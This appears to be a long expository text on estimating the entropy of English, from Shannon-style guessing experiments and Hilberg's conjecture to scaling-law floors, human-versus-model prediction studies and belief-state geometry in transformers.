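Other researchers have extrapolated much further. *Data Compression and Entropy Estimates by Non-sequential Recursive Pair Substitution*, from 2002, describes a method that repeatedly replaces a frequent pair of symbols with one new symbol. On about 150 megabytes of books, mostly novels, the method directly gave 1.8 bits per character. The researchers extrapolated to 0.7, plus or minus 0.2, but warned against taking that figure too seriously because the extrapolation was so long.

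Ren and colleagues repeated the guessing game with far more people, collecting 172,954 predictions from 683 subjects recruited online, on 225 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The first guess was right less than 20% of the time for the first letter of a sentence and nearly 80% of the time by the hundredth. The lowest upper bound on the entropy from all the data was 1.41 bits per character, with about 70 characters of context.

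To see what a smaller experiment would have found, the researchers repeatedly drew 100 sessions at random from their data and estimated the upper bound for unlimited context from each draw. The middle 90% of these estimates ran from 1.12 to 1.47 bits, and the average was 1.34. Draws of 1,000 sessions averaged 1.41 bits. Small samples tend to give estimates that are too low because they miss rare surprises, so Shannon's upper bound may also be too low.

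The headline estimate, 1.22 bits, comes from only the 1,000 sessions with the fewest guesses per letter. Ren and colleagues reasoned that entropy concerns the best possible prediction, so they should use the best predictors. But picking sessions by score probably also favors easy sentences and lucky guesses, and nobody could stop an online subject from looking up the article. The estimate also depends on a curve that extends the results to unlimited context. The 1.22 bits is weaker evidence of English's entropy than the 1.41 bits from all the subjects.

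| Source | Method | Bits per character | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | One person guessing, 100 letters known | 0.6 to 1.3 | Lower and upper bounds, from a small sample |
| Cover and King | Twelve people betting | about 1.25 combined | Estimated upper bound, from a small sample |
| Brown and colleagues | Program using the two previous words | 1.75 | Upper bound, for 95 characters |
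| Mahoney | Program playing the guessing game | below 1.0 or 1.1 | Inference from a trend |
| Ren and colleagues | 683 people guessing | 1.41 | Upper bound, about 70 characters of context |
| Ren and colleagues | Their 1,000 best sessions | 1.22 | Upper bound, extrapolated to unlimited context |

Some of the spread in estimates comes from the texts. Shannon noted that subjects generally did worse on newspapers, scientific work and poetry than on ordinary literary English. Moradi and colleagues had eight people guess the 32nd letter of passages from a novel, a children's book, a government document and a textbook on digital signal processing. Seven of the eight found the textbook easiest to predict. The upper bound on the textbook's entropy also ranged from 1.62 to 2.28 bits, depending on who was guessing. An estimate of "the entropy of English" from this kind of experiment is therefore specific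 to the kind of text used and the people guessing.

### Hilberg's conjecture

Even for one kind of text, the floor is lower for a predictor that can read further back, and early experiments found different limits to this effect. Moradi and colleagues describe a study in which Burton and Licklider showed subjects up to about 10,000 letters from passages in ten novels. Seeing more than 32 letters did not clearly help. Moradi and colleagues found the same limit in their own experiment, but the subjects of Ren and colleagues kept improving up to about 100 characters.

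A person who gains nothing from a longer context may be failing to use it. In 1990 the German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg replotted Shannon's results with logarithmic scales on both axes and found that the points fell roughly on a straight line. According to *Excess entropy in natural language* (Dębowski, 2018), Hilberg conjectured that the total entropy of a passage grows in proportion to the square root of its length, however long the passage gets. A passage four times as long would then contain only twice as much information. The entropy of the next character would fall in inverse proportion to the square root of the context length. If it were 1.3 bits after 100 characters, it would be 0.13 bits after 10,000 and 0.013 after a million.

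The entropy rate would then be zero, so a reader who knew the true probabilities and an infinite stretch of earlier text could predict the next character with certainty. A reader with a finite memory still couldn't predict everything, and long texts would still contain more information than short ones. Dębowski finds a zero rate unrealistic, though he adds that "we may be wrong".

English is usually thought to have a positive entropy rate of around one bit per character. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026), Zhong, Sivan and colleagues try to explain that figure with a model that repeatedly divides a text into smaller, meaningful chunks. In *Upper Bound of Entropy Rate Revisited* (2016), Takahira, Tanaka-Ishii and Dębowski compressed up to 7.8 gigabytes of text in six languages and extrapolated their results to text of unlimited length. A new curve fitted the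 results better than earlier ones and suggested rates that were still positive but 20% lower than previously reported.

No finite amount of text can settle whether the entropy rate of English is above zero, because the answer depends on the curve used to extrapolate from the results. Ren and colleagues used a curve that allowed for a positive rate, but one that falls to zero would also have fitted reasonably well, and they don't rule out a rate of zero.

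### Ten thousand characters of context

Language models can use much more context than people in a guessing game, and they give a probability for every possible next token. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026) used four models: OLMo 2 and Llama 3.2 with about 1 billion parameters each, Qwen3 with 8 billion, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model they trained themselves. They measured the average loss, which they call the code length, at each position in long stretches of text. Their own model could read up to 2,048 tokens, and they tested the others on up to 4,096, which is more than 10,000 characters.

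On C4, a large collection of filtered web pages, the loss after 100 characters was within Shannon's bounds. With more context, it kept falling slowly as far as the researchers could measure it. Beyond 1,000 characters, three of the models agreed almost perfectly. The researchers' own model, trained on at least 100 times less text, did somewhat worse but showed the same pattern. The loss on English Wikipedia also kept falling. Poetry from Project Gutenberg was harder to predict, and its loss seemed to level off, though the researchers tested it only up to 2,048 tokens.

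As the context grew, the models became slightly less uncertain about most tokens and almost completely certain about a growing share of them. These two changes each lowered the average uncertainty on web text by about the same amount. The researchers found no sign that spelling and grammar produced this near-certainty at short range. As they trained their own model, its loss at short contexts quickly approached its final value, but it learned to use distant text late, so its loss at long contexts improved much more slowly. This fits Branwen's picture, in which a network learns the local regularities first.

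Scheibner and colleagues also looked for long-range connections without using a model. They counted how often each pair of characters occurs a given distance apart, and from this calculated the pair's mutual information, which measures how much knowing one character helps predict the other. Most of the mutual information is gone after 5 to 10 characters, but a small part persists over thousands. On C4, this long-range part falls by only about a quarter each time the distance grows tenfold. On Wikipedia, it is weaker and seems to fall more sharply beyond about 1,000 characters.

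The results are consistent with a zero entropy rate but don't establish one, and the loss falls much more slowly than Hilberg's square-root rule predicts. A model's average loss is also only an upper bound on the entropy, so some of the decline could reflect how well these models use contexts of different lengths. The researchers caution that the differences between genres may come from the texts themselves or from how much similar text was in the models' training data. They also started each web page near its beginning, so text predicted from a longer context came later on the page. That text would be easier to predict if the later parts of long pages are more repetitive.

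One possible reason distant text helps the models is that a whole document may share some hidden property, such as its topic or style, which the model identifies more precisely as it reads. In Andreas's encyclopedia, the author's type is such a property, but a few propositions are usually enough to identify it, so further reading soon stops helping. For the loss to keep falling over thousands of characters, there must be much more to learn from the text. Scheibner and colleagues calculate that, if a shared property explains the decline, the text must have very little entropy left once the property is known, less than half a bit per character.

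### Dębowski's theorem on facts

Dębowski has studied what kind of source could behave this way. He starts from a weaker version of Hilberg's conjecture that allows a positive entropy rate. If H(n) is the entropy of a passage of n characters, then the information shared by two adjacent passages of that length is 2H(n) − H(2n). Under the weaker conjecture, this shared information grows like a power of n, such as its square root.

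Suppose, for example, that H(n) = hn + c√n, where h is the entropy rate. Then

$$2H(n)-H(2n) = 2hn + 2c\sqrt n - 2hn - c\sqrt{2n} \approx 0.59\,c\sqrt n$$

The entropy rate cancels out of the calculation of how much information a text's two halves share. The halves can therefore share more and more information as the text gets longer, however much unpredictable detail it contains.

Simple sources don't behave like this. If a text comes from a machine with k hidden states, neighbouring passages share at most log k of information, however long they are. Neighbouring sequences of tosses from a coin with an unknown bias can share more, since both reveal something about the bias. But determining each further binary digit of the bias takes about four times as many tosses, so the number of known digits grows only logarithmically with the length. *Hilberg Exponents* (2014) gives logarithmic growth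 as the rule for any source with a fixed number of unknown parameters.

Dębowski's own example, the Santa Fe process, does have the faster growth. It starts with an endless numbered list of yes-or-no facts, each settled in advance by a fair coin toss. The text is a series of statements such as "fact 17 is true", and every later statement about fact 17 gives the same answer. Some facts come up far more often than others. If fact k comes up with a probability proportional to 1/k², each of about the first 78 facts will appear at least once on average in a text of 10,000 statements, and each of about the first 780 in a text of a million. A longer text keeps repeating the common facts while reaching rarer ones, and because the answers never change, one passage helps a reader predict the next.

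Dębowski's theorem generalises this example. Suppose a reader can infer at least about $n^\beta$ independent facts from a text of n characters, where β is between 0 and 1. Then, for arbitrarily large n, neighbouring passages of n characters share at least a constant times $n^\beta$ of information, because both passages depend on the same facts. A reader who has learned those facts from the first passage knows something about the second.

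The theorem assumes that the source has a finite alphabet and that its statistics don't change over time. It also assumes that there are infinitely many facts, each independent of the others and equally likely to be true or false. The facts must stay fixed throughout a text, and a reader must be able to work out each one by a fixed method from enough text, starting anywhere. Real facts often depend on one another, and many change. Dębowski has shown that a version of the Santa Fe process with changing facts keeps the same growth if the facts change rarely enough compared with how often the text mentions them.

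A related theorem shows that a text describing $n^\beta$ facts must contain at least about $n^\beta/\log n$ different words, if the text also satisfies a condition that rules out very long repetitions. Here "words" are the repeated strings that a certain kind of compression program finds, which often match ordinary words. Linguists have long known that the number of different words in a text grows roughly as a power of its length, a pattern called Herdan's law. The theorem offers an explanation for this pattern, which is that texts keep describing new facts, and describing them takes new words.

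For the argument about language models, this theorem is the closest formal link between the entropy of language and a world that the text describes. It shows that when a source has enough stable facts behind it, a predictor does better by learning them. But it doesn't prove that such facts are responsible whenever distant passages share a lot of information, because some other kind of source might have the same property.

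It is also unclear whether real language meets the condition. *Hilberg Exponents* reports that estimates from one standard compression method show power-law growth both for natural language and for sources with a fixed number of parameters, so that method can't distinguish them. A second method shows power-law growth for language and logarithmic growth for the fixed-parameter sources, as expected. However, *A Preadapted Universal Switch Distribution for Testing Hilberg's Conjecture* (2013) explains that researchers could put an upper limit on the exponent β but had no computational way to find a lower limit. The continuing decline that Scheibner and colleagues measured fits the conjecture, but over a limited range it could also fit other patterns of growth.

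The theorem also doesn't specify what the facts are about. Dębowski leaves identifying them in actual texts to future research. His candidates include physical constants, geography, the vocabulary and grammar of a language, and the invented worlds of novels. The theorem would treat Sherlock Holmes's address the same way as the boiling point of water, since texts repeat both consistently and both help a reader predict what comes next.

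## How close are language models to the floor, and to human predictors?

Guessing games and compression programs leave a wide range of possible values for the entropy of English. Since 2020, researchers have also tried to estimate the floor by training language models of many sizes, fitting a curve to their losses, and working out what value the curve approaches. A precise estimate would show how much further future models could reduce the loss.

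### How a scaling law gives a floor

The curve is called a scaling law. The best-known version comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced Chinchilla:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants that the researchers fit to the measured losses. The term with N is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the term with D is the extra loss from its limited training text. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, calls these two terms approximation error and estimation error. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow, which leaves E, the fitted floor. Hoffmann and colleagues describe E as the loss of an ideal predictor and say it should correspond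 to the entropy of natural text.

Chinchilla's developers trained the 70-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens, about 20 per parameter. With the constants from the original fit, the size term is 0.085 nats per token, the data term is 0.142 and E is 1.693. The predicted loss is the sum of the three, 1.92 nats per token, of which the first two terms, 0.23 together, are reducible.

Nobody can train a model with unlimited parameters on unlimited text, so E is always an extrapolation, and small errors in the measured losses can change the estimate a lot. Suppose models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, all with plenty of training text, have losses of 2.60, 2.30 and 2.12. The first tenfold increase in size lowered the loss by 0.30 and the second by 0.18, which is 0.6 times as much. If each further tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.6 times as much as the one before, the remaining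 reductions add up to 0.27, which puts the floor at 1.85. If the largest model's loss were 2.11 instead, the same calculation would give a floor of 1.78, and a loss of 2.13 would give 1.91.

### How far the fitted floor moves

In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues fitted a power law plus a constant to the loss of models of images, video and mathematical problems. They interpreted the constant as the entropy of the data and the rest as the KL divergence between the data and the model. On photographs shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, the loss clearly levelled off at about 3.12 nats per colour value. Models with a billion parameters came within a few nats per image of this floor.

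For text, the researchers used results from GPT-3 and earlier models, whose losses had not levelled off. They fitted a power law with no constant and wrote that they could not yet give a meaningful estimate of the entropy of language. A curve of this kind falls towards zero, so it can't hold indefinitely if text has any entropy. Even where their fits included a constant, its value wasn't always stable. For mathematical problems, it was 0.28 nats per token when they fitted the losses against model size and 0.14 when they fitted them against computing power. They thought one of their training settings might have distorted the second fit.

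Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues had enough models to fit a floor for text, and got 1.69 nats per token. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce this result. They didn't have the original data, so they read the losses of about 240 models, to within about 0.01, from the colours of the dots in a figure in Hoffmann's paper. Their fit gave a floor of 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03.

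The original team confirmed that the difference arose because their fitting program had averaged the errors over the models instead of adding them up. The smaller numbers made the program stop before it had found the best constants. The same mistake made the results look far too precise. The paper gave a range of only 0.454 to 0.455 for an exponent that describes how model size should grow with computing power, and Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow range would take about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) independently extracted the figure's data again and found a range more than forty times as wide.

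The correction changes how far Chinchilla appears to be from the floor:

| Nats per token | Original fit | Re-fit |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted floor, E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Extra loss from limited training text | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 1.92 | 1.97 |

The two predictions for Chinchilla's loss differ by less than 3%, but the reducible part falls by almost a third, from 0.23 nats to 0.16. Another fit, in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), implies a floor of 1.87 nats per token. That fit used losses Hoffmann and colleagues measured on C4, so some of the difference between the floors may come from the text.

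Even with a corrected fitting program, quite different curves can fit the same losses almost equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, ran the standard method on four published sets of training runs and then searched for other curves that fitted at least as well. When they extended these curves to 300 times the computing power of the largest run, the curves' estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. Some of this difference arose because the standard method had not found the best fit. But with artificial data, the estimates from two curves whose fitting errors were within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of about 75.

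*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that Hoffmann's formula predicts losses less accurately the further it extrapolates in computing power. The floor is the formula's prediction for unlimited computing power, which is the longest possible extrapolation. The formula may also have the wrong form. Majumdar derives a law in which only the larger of the two extra terms counts, with their sum as a special case.

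### The lowest measured losses

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues made the most recent estimate. To get text that the models were unlikely to have seen in training, they took pages from an August 2026 crawl of the web, kept long English prose that mentioned a date between June and August, and limited how many pages could come from related sites. This left 96 passages. They gave each model up to 1,024 tokens of a passage and measured its loss on everything after the first 64. They scored about 430,000 bytes of text for each model.

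| Model | Nats per byte | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 14 million parameters (average of six) | 0.915 | 1.32 |
| Pythia, 405 million parameters (average of eight) | 0.588 | 0.85 |
| Delphi, 9.7 billion parameters (average of three) | 0.446 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.395 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.366 | 0.53 |
| GLM-4.5-Base | 0.353 | 0.51 |
| Kimi-K2-Base | 0.340 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 0.334 | 0.48 |

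"Base" in a name means the model has only been pretrained. All of these models have public weights, so a commercial system that outsiders can't test this way might have a lower loss.

To estimate the floor, the researchers fitted curves to 28 groups of models from five families, none larger than about 15 billion parameters. Each family had its own curve, but all five shared one floor. The best fit put it at 0.317 nats per byte, or 0.46 bits. Floors from 0.260 to 0.352 nats fitted nearly as well. But Kimi-K2-Base and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had losses below 0.352, and a model's expected loss can't be below the floor. The researchers therefore lowered the top of the range to 0.334, the lowest loss they had measured, which made the final range 0.38 to 0.48 bits.

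The top of this range is the best model's loss, so it will drop when someone tests a better model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base is 0.02 bits per byte above the best-fitting floor, which is 5% of its loss. The gap is 0.11 bits, or 22% of its loss, if the floor is at the bottom of the range, and zero if the floor is at the top. The bottom of the range isn't a firm limit either, because it depends on the shape of the curves and on assumptions about the errors that the researchers treat as approximate. They call uncertainty about the floor the most important limitation of their results.

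Even a gap of 0.02 bits could correspond to a lot of knowledge. In Branwen's example, knowing that Janelle is a woman's name lowered the loss by about 0.001 bits per character over a whole text. The gap could contain more than twenty regularities of that size, or over two hundred of the errors that he estimates at less than 0.0001 bits each.

Henighan and colleagues found evidence for this idea in images. They took models trained to predict images and trained them further to recognise what a photograph showed. Larger models were better at this, and the improvement continued at sizes where the loss on predicting images had almost stopped falling. They concluded that much of the meaning may lie in "the last few bits". The further training used labelled examples, so larger models may have done better partly because they learned more from those. The experiment shows that larger models can still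 be more useful when the loss curve is nearly flat, though it doesn't show that the same holds for text.

### Why the figures are below Shannon's lower bound

A loss of 0.48 bits per byte doesn't contradict Shannon's lower bound of 0.6 bits per letter, because the bound applied to a reader who could see 100 letters, while the models could see up to 1,024 tokens, which is several thousand characters. Scheibner and colleagues found that the loss keeps falling over distances like these. Shannon's bound also came from a small sample, so it may be too high.

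The type of text also makes a large difference. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tested five of the larger models on C4, whose pages date from 2019. The models had more chance to see C4 in training, yet all five had higher losses on it than on the new text. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B had a loss of 0.69 bits per byte on C4 and 0.57 on the 2026 pages. The new passages were evidently easier for reasons other than memorisation.

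Some memorisation is still likely. A page from 2026 can quote an old speech or carry a standard privacy notice, and the researchers say their selection doesn't exclude such material. A model that has seen a passage many times can predict it almost perfectly, as could a person who knew it by heart. Shannon, however, used text that was unfamiliar to his subject.

Counting bytes instead of letters could raise or lower the figure. Web pages contain capitals, digits and punctuation, which Shannon left out and which make the next symbol harder to predict. But some of the extra bytes add almost no uncertainty. A space nearly always follows a comma, and a curly quotation mark takes up three bytes, the second of which is easy to predict from the first.

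For their small character-level models, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a floor of 0.59 bits per byte on educational web pages with at most 512 bytes of context. On the same text with the same context limit, Kimi-K2-Base had a loss of 0.64 bits per byte and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had 0.68, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had the lower loss on the 2026 pages. So which model is closest to the floor depends on the text and on how much context the model gets.

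### Text that is determined but looks random

A fitted floor can also be too high if some pattern is beyond what transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, can compute at any size. The loss from that pattern never goes away, so the fit includes it in E. Henighan and colleagues state the assumption needed to read the constant as entropy, which is that a transformer with unlimited data, size and computing power could match the true probabilities exactly.

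Encryption gives an extreme example. Suppose a page contains 10,000 characters of English, followed by the same text encrypted by a known method with a secret 128-bit key. The encrypted copy adds at most 128 bits of entropy to the page. A predictor with unlimited computing power could try every possible key on the start of the encrypted copy, find the right one and predict the rest. No real computer could try all 2¹²⁸ keys, so a real predictor can't tell the encrypted bytes from random ones. Its loss is about 8 bits per byte, or about 80,000 bits in total. Almost none of this loss is entropy, but no model that anyone could build would reduce it.

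Xu and colleagues, in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), define a kind of information that takes such limits into account. Let V be the set of predictors that an observer is able to use. The observer's uncertainty about Y after seeing X is the lowest expected loss that any predictor f in V can achieve:

$$H_V(Y\mid X) = \inf_{f\in V}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log f(Y\mid X)\bigr]$$

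The usable information that X gives about Y is how much seeing X lowers this uncertainty, H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X). If V contains every possible predictor, these quantities are the same as Shannon's. If it contains fewer, H_V(Y | X) can be higher than the true entropy but never lower. In Shannon's theory, processing a message can't add information to it, but *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that decrypting a text increases its usable information.

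At best, a scaling-law fit estimates H_V for the networks that researchers know how to train. The text's entropy could be lower than this estimate, and a different kind of predictor might get below the fitted floor. This also limits the argument's fourth premise, that training keeps lowering the loss towards the floor. If working out a character's motive took more computation than a network can do, the network would never predict the motive, even though it affected the text.

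The order of a text also affects how hard it is to predict. If a page gives two large prime numbers and then their product, a predictor only has to multiply. If the product comes first, the predictor has to factor it, which can be practically impossible. The total entropy is the same either way. A detective story can be a milder case, because an author who already knows the culprit can plant clues fairly easily, while the reader has to work backwards from them.

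Finzi and colleagues, in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), divide the information in data into "epiplexity", the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn, and time-bounded entropy, which will always look random to that observer. The random part includes the output of pseudorandom number generators, even though they follow fixed rules. By this account, two collections of text could have the same floor but very different amounts of structure to learn, because the floor measures only what remains unpredictable.

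Ordinary prose contains little encrypted text, and nobody has measured how much computational limits add to the fitted floors above. A more familiar source of uncertainty is missing context. Majumdar separates the gaps that more context could fill from those that would remain. If an article is about to give the score of a football match, adding another report of the match to the context would make the score predictable. A poet's choice between two equally good words might stay uncertain no matter what the model read.

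### People against language models

One widely cited presentation gave humans a perplexity of about 12 per word and GPT-3 20.5. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) traced the human figure to a study in which people rated how human some sentences seemed. The researchers then guessed human perplexity by extending a curve well beyond the weak language models of the time. Nobody in the study predicted any words, so the figure is weak evidence for the common assumption that humans are close to the floor and that language models have been catching up with them.

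Shlegeris and colleagues tested 60 people, whom they recruited from their laboratory's staff and advisers and from a Facebook group and paid $30 an hour. Each participant used a website to work through a random piece of web text one token at a time, guessing the most likely next token and then seeing the right answer. The participants made 18,530 guesses. The researchers left out the 6.3% of cases in which the right answer was something participants couldn't enter, such as a line break.

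On average, the participants' guesses were right 29% of the time. GPT-3's top guess was right 56% of the time on the same text collection. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which has about a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, did better than every participant. Practice didn't seem to help much, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, all scored between 26% and 32%. Shannon's subject was right 80% of the time when she knew the previous 100 letters, but she was guessing letters, many of them in the middle of a word she could already recognise.

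Memorisation of the test text probably had little effect on the models' accuracy. The researchers tested three models both on text from their training set and on text held out from it, and the accuracies were nearly identical, for example 54.5% and 54.7% for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. A stronger objection to the comparison is that people aren't used to tokens. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, 62% of the total, the gap between people and models shrank considerably. They couldn't tell whether this was because whole words are fairer to people or because the filter had removed many rare names, which models know better.

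Top guesses also don't measure how well people judge the other possibilities, so a second experiment estimated human perplexity. People can't write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, but they can compare two. Let h(y) be the probability a person gives to the true next token y, and let r(x) be the probability they give to token x divided by h(y). Since the person's probabilities add up to 1, the ratios over the whole vocabulary, including r(y) = 1, add up to 1/h(y). For example, if a person gave the only three possible tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first was correct, the ratios would be 1, 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 2, or 1/0.5.

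In each round, a participant saw up to 120 tokens of text and two candidates for the next token, the true one and one generated by GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. The participant then estimated the probability that a given candidate was the true one, choosing from eleven options ranging from 1% to 99%. Because GPT-2 generated likely alternatives, the researchers could estimate perplexity from a few comparisons instead of 50,000, after correcting for how often GPT-2 would pick each token. Fifty-four people took part, and the analysis used 1,640 comparisons covering 120 places in the text. The researchers put other language models through the same procedure, rounding their answers to the same eleven options. Human perplexity was higher than that of GPT-2 small.

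This experiment is weaker evidence than the first. It assumes that everyone has the same probabilities in mind, and it covers only 120 tokens. Some participants found it hard to understand the scoring system, which was meant to stop them from simply trying to spot the machine's choice. People with good intuitions about language may also be bad at putting numbers on them, which would raise the estimated perplexity. However, the method underestimates the perplexity of any predictor very different from GPT-2. This error reached half a bit in tests on other models, though the researchers say the difference between people and models was much larger. They conclude that human perplexity is probably high but that they have no good way to measure it precisely.

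The accuracy result also has some support from an independent study by Goldstein and others, cited by Shlegeris and colleagues. The combined guesses of 50 people about a podcast transcript were right 28% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-2. Estimates from letter-guessing and betting suggest that people's loss is above 1 bit per character, more than twice the lowest loss on the 2026 web pages. The texts and contexts differ, but people's estimated loss is so much higher that they are unlikely to be near the floor.

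In 2022, language models were still worse than people at most other things, including answering questions and writing code. GPT-2 was better at predicting the next token than people who could write far more coherent text. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a predictor has to give suitable probabilities to every good continuation, while a writer needs only one. Remembering names, set phrases and page layouts also helps a model predict web text, and no person could match its memory for them. A model that saves 0.05 bits per character this way could lack fifty pieces of knowledge that each save 0.001 bits per character and still match the loss of a person who has them all.

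A model with a human-level loss therefore needn't understand what it reads as well as a person does. People understand stories well but predict their exact wording rather badly. The argument doesn't require matching loss to imply matching understanding, because it concerns what a model has to learn to get close to the floor.

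## Does a low loss prove that a model tracks the state of the world?

For some artificial sources, we can calculate exactly what a predictor must track to reach the lowest possible loss. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) begins with a source that prints 0, then 1, then the result of a fair coin toss, and repeats the three steps forever. A stretch of its output might read 011010010. Nothing in the text marks where a cycle begins.

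Half the symbols are 0 and half are 1, so a predictor that uses only these frequencies has a loss of 1 bit per symbol. A predictor that also tracks the source's place in the cycle has no loss on two of every three symbols and a loss of 1 bit on the third, so its average loss is 1/3 bit per symbol, the lowest possible. The first predictor's loss is 2/3 bit higher because it doesn't track the source's hidden state, which here is just its place in the cycle.

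### Working out the hidden state

A predictor can't see the hidden state, so it has to infer it from the symbols. An ideal reader who knows the rules but starts at a random point gives each of the three steps a probability of 1/3. The source always prints 1 at the second step, prints it half the time at the coin toss, and never prints it at the first step. If the first symbol she sees is 1, it is therefore twice as likely to have come from the second step as from the coin toss. The next symbol will then come from the coin toss with probability 2/3 and will be the first step's 0 with probability 1/3. If it is also 1, she knows which step she has reached, because two 1s in a row can only be the second step followed by the coin toss.

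The reader's probabilities for the hidden states make up her belief state. Write them as a row of numbers, η, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the matrix that gives, for each pair of states, the probability that the source prints x and moves from one to the other. After she sees x, her new belief state is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1}$$

where **1** is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability she had given to x, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. She needs only the old belief state and the new symbol, so she never has to reread the text.

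A predictor could also do without a belief state and simply look at the last few symbols:

| Previous symbols used | Lowest possible loss | Excess over the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 bits | 0.667 bits |
| 1 | 0.918 bits | 0.585 bits |
| 2 | 0.667 bits | 0.333 bits |
| 3 | 0.333 bits | 0 |

The excesses add up to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits, the information needed to identify one of three equally likely starting points. On average, our reader's excess loss totals this much over her first three symbols and is zero after that.

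### Histories with different futures

In a sequence that repeats 0, 1 and the result of a fair coin toss (0 or 1), a reader who starts at an unknown point and sees either 01 or 10 should give 0 and 1 equal probability for the next symbol. But after 01, the coin toss is next, so the symbol after it must be 0. After 10, that later symbol is 0 only a quarter of the time. A predictor that forgot which pair it had seen would predict the next symbol just as well but would have a higher loss on the one after it.

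Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, turn this into a general definition. They put two histories h and h′ in the same group if they give the same probabilities to everything that could follow:

$$h \sim h' \iff P(\text{future}\mid h) = P(\text{future}\mid h')\ \text{for every possible future}$$

Shalizi and Crutchfield call these groups of histories causal states. One way to find them is to group histories by their probabilities for the next symbol, then split the groups wherever the probabilities for the next two symbols differ, then the next three, and so on. Once you know the causal state, nothing else about the past helps you predict. For sources whose statistics don't change over time, they prove that no other grouping of histories predicts better, and that any other grouping that predicts as well is more complex. The coin-toss source has three causal states,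 one for each place in the cycle.

If a model's loss is exactly at the floor, its average KL divergence from the true distribution is zero. KL divergence is never negative, so it must then be zero in every context that can occur. This means the model's next-token probabilities are all correct in those contexts, and multiplying them along a continuation gives the correct probability of the whole continuation. The model, as a function from text to probabilities, must therefore distinguish any two histories that give different probabilities to what follows.

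But it need not store the distinction in any one place. A recurrent network must, because its running memory is its only access to the past, but a transformer can look back at every earlier token in its context each time it makes a prediction. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that a next-token predictor can be exactly right even though the internal vector passed to its output step isn't enough to predict the rest of the text. In our example, a transformer could pass on the same vector, meaning "fifty-fifty", after both 01 and 10. All its predictions would still be correct, because it would work out its place again from the text at the next symbol.

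### Belief states in small transformers

The theory therefore does not determine what a trained transformer contains. Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on symbols from sources with three to five hidden states, then used a linear probe to look for belief states in the activations. The probe finds the weighted sums of activations that best match the ideal reader's probabilities.

One source, Mess3, has three hidden states and prints A, B or C. A belief state for it consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so we can draw it as a point in a triangle. The points for all possible texts form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The probe found a plane in the network's 64-dimensional final activations in which the points formed nearly the same fractal.

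The pattern emerged gradually during training and became more accurate as the loss fell. It also appeared when the researchers fitted the probe on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states so that each was paired with the wrong text, the probe put every point near the centre of the triangle. This makes it unlikely that the probe had simply fitted a large set of activations to the expected shape.

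For Mess3, though, belief states and next-token probabilities contain the same information. A better test is a source that prints two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit. The distances between the network's representations closely matched the distances between belief states, with an R² of 0.95 (the share of variation explained, where 1 is a perfect fit). The R² was only 0.31 for distances between next-token probabilities. So the network kept information that was useful only for later predictions.

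The researchers found all of these belief states only when they combined the activations from every layer. This fits the theory, since the last layer needs only the probabilities for the next token. An accurate predictor also doesn't have to represent belief states in a form that a linear probe can read. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-set parameters that predicts the same source perfectly but doesn't represent its belief states linearly. The evidence that trained transformers represent them linearly therefore comes from experiments, since a low loss doesn't guarantee it.

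*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) refers to similar results for recurrent networks. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), a transformer learned from two sources that influence each other, and a linear probe recovered the belief state for each source with an R² of at least 0.992.

### Larger models and more natural text

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six public language models with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model 20,000 letters from an artificial source in its prompt, with no further training. They used 40 such sources, including 30 they had designed, which were therefore unlikely to be in the training data. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. For each source and model, the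 best probe recovered the belief states with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

Some of that success is probably an artefact. For three of the four families of sources, R² was also surprisingly high when the letters were independent or each depended only on the one before. The models' predictions were good but not ideal. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, typically predicted about as accurately as an ideal predictor that sees only the last three to five letters.

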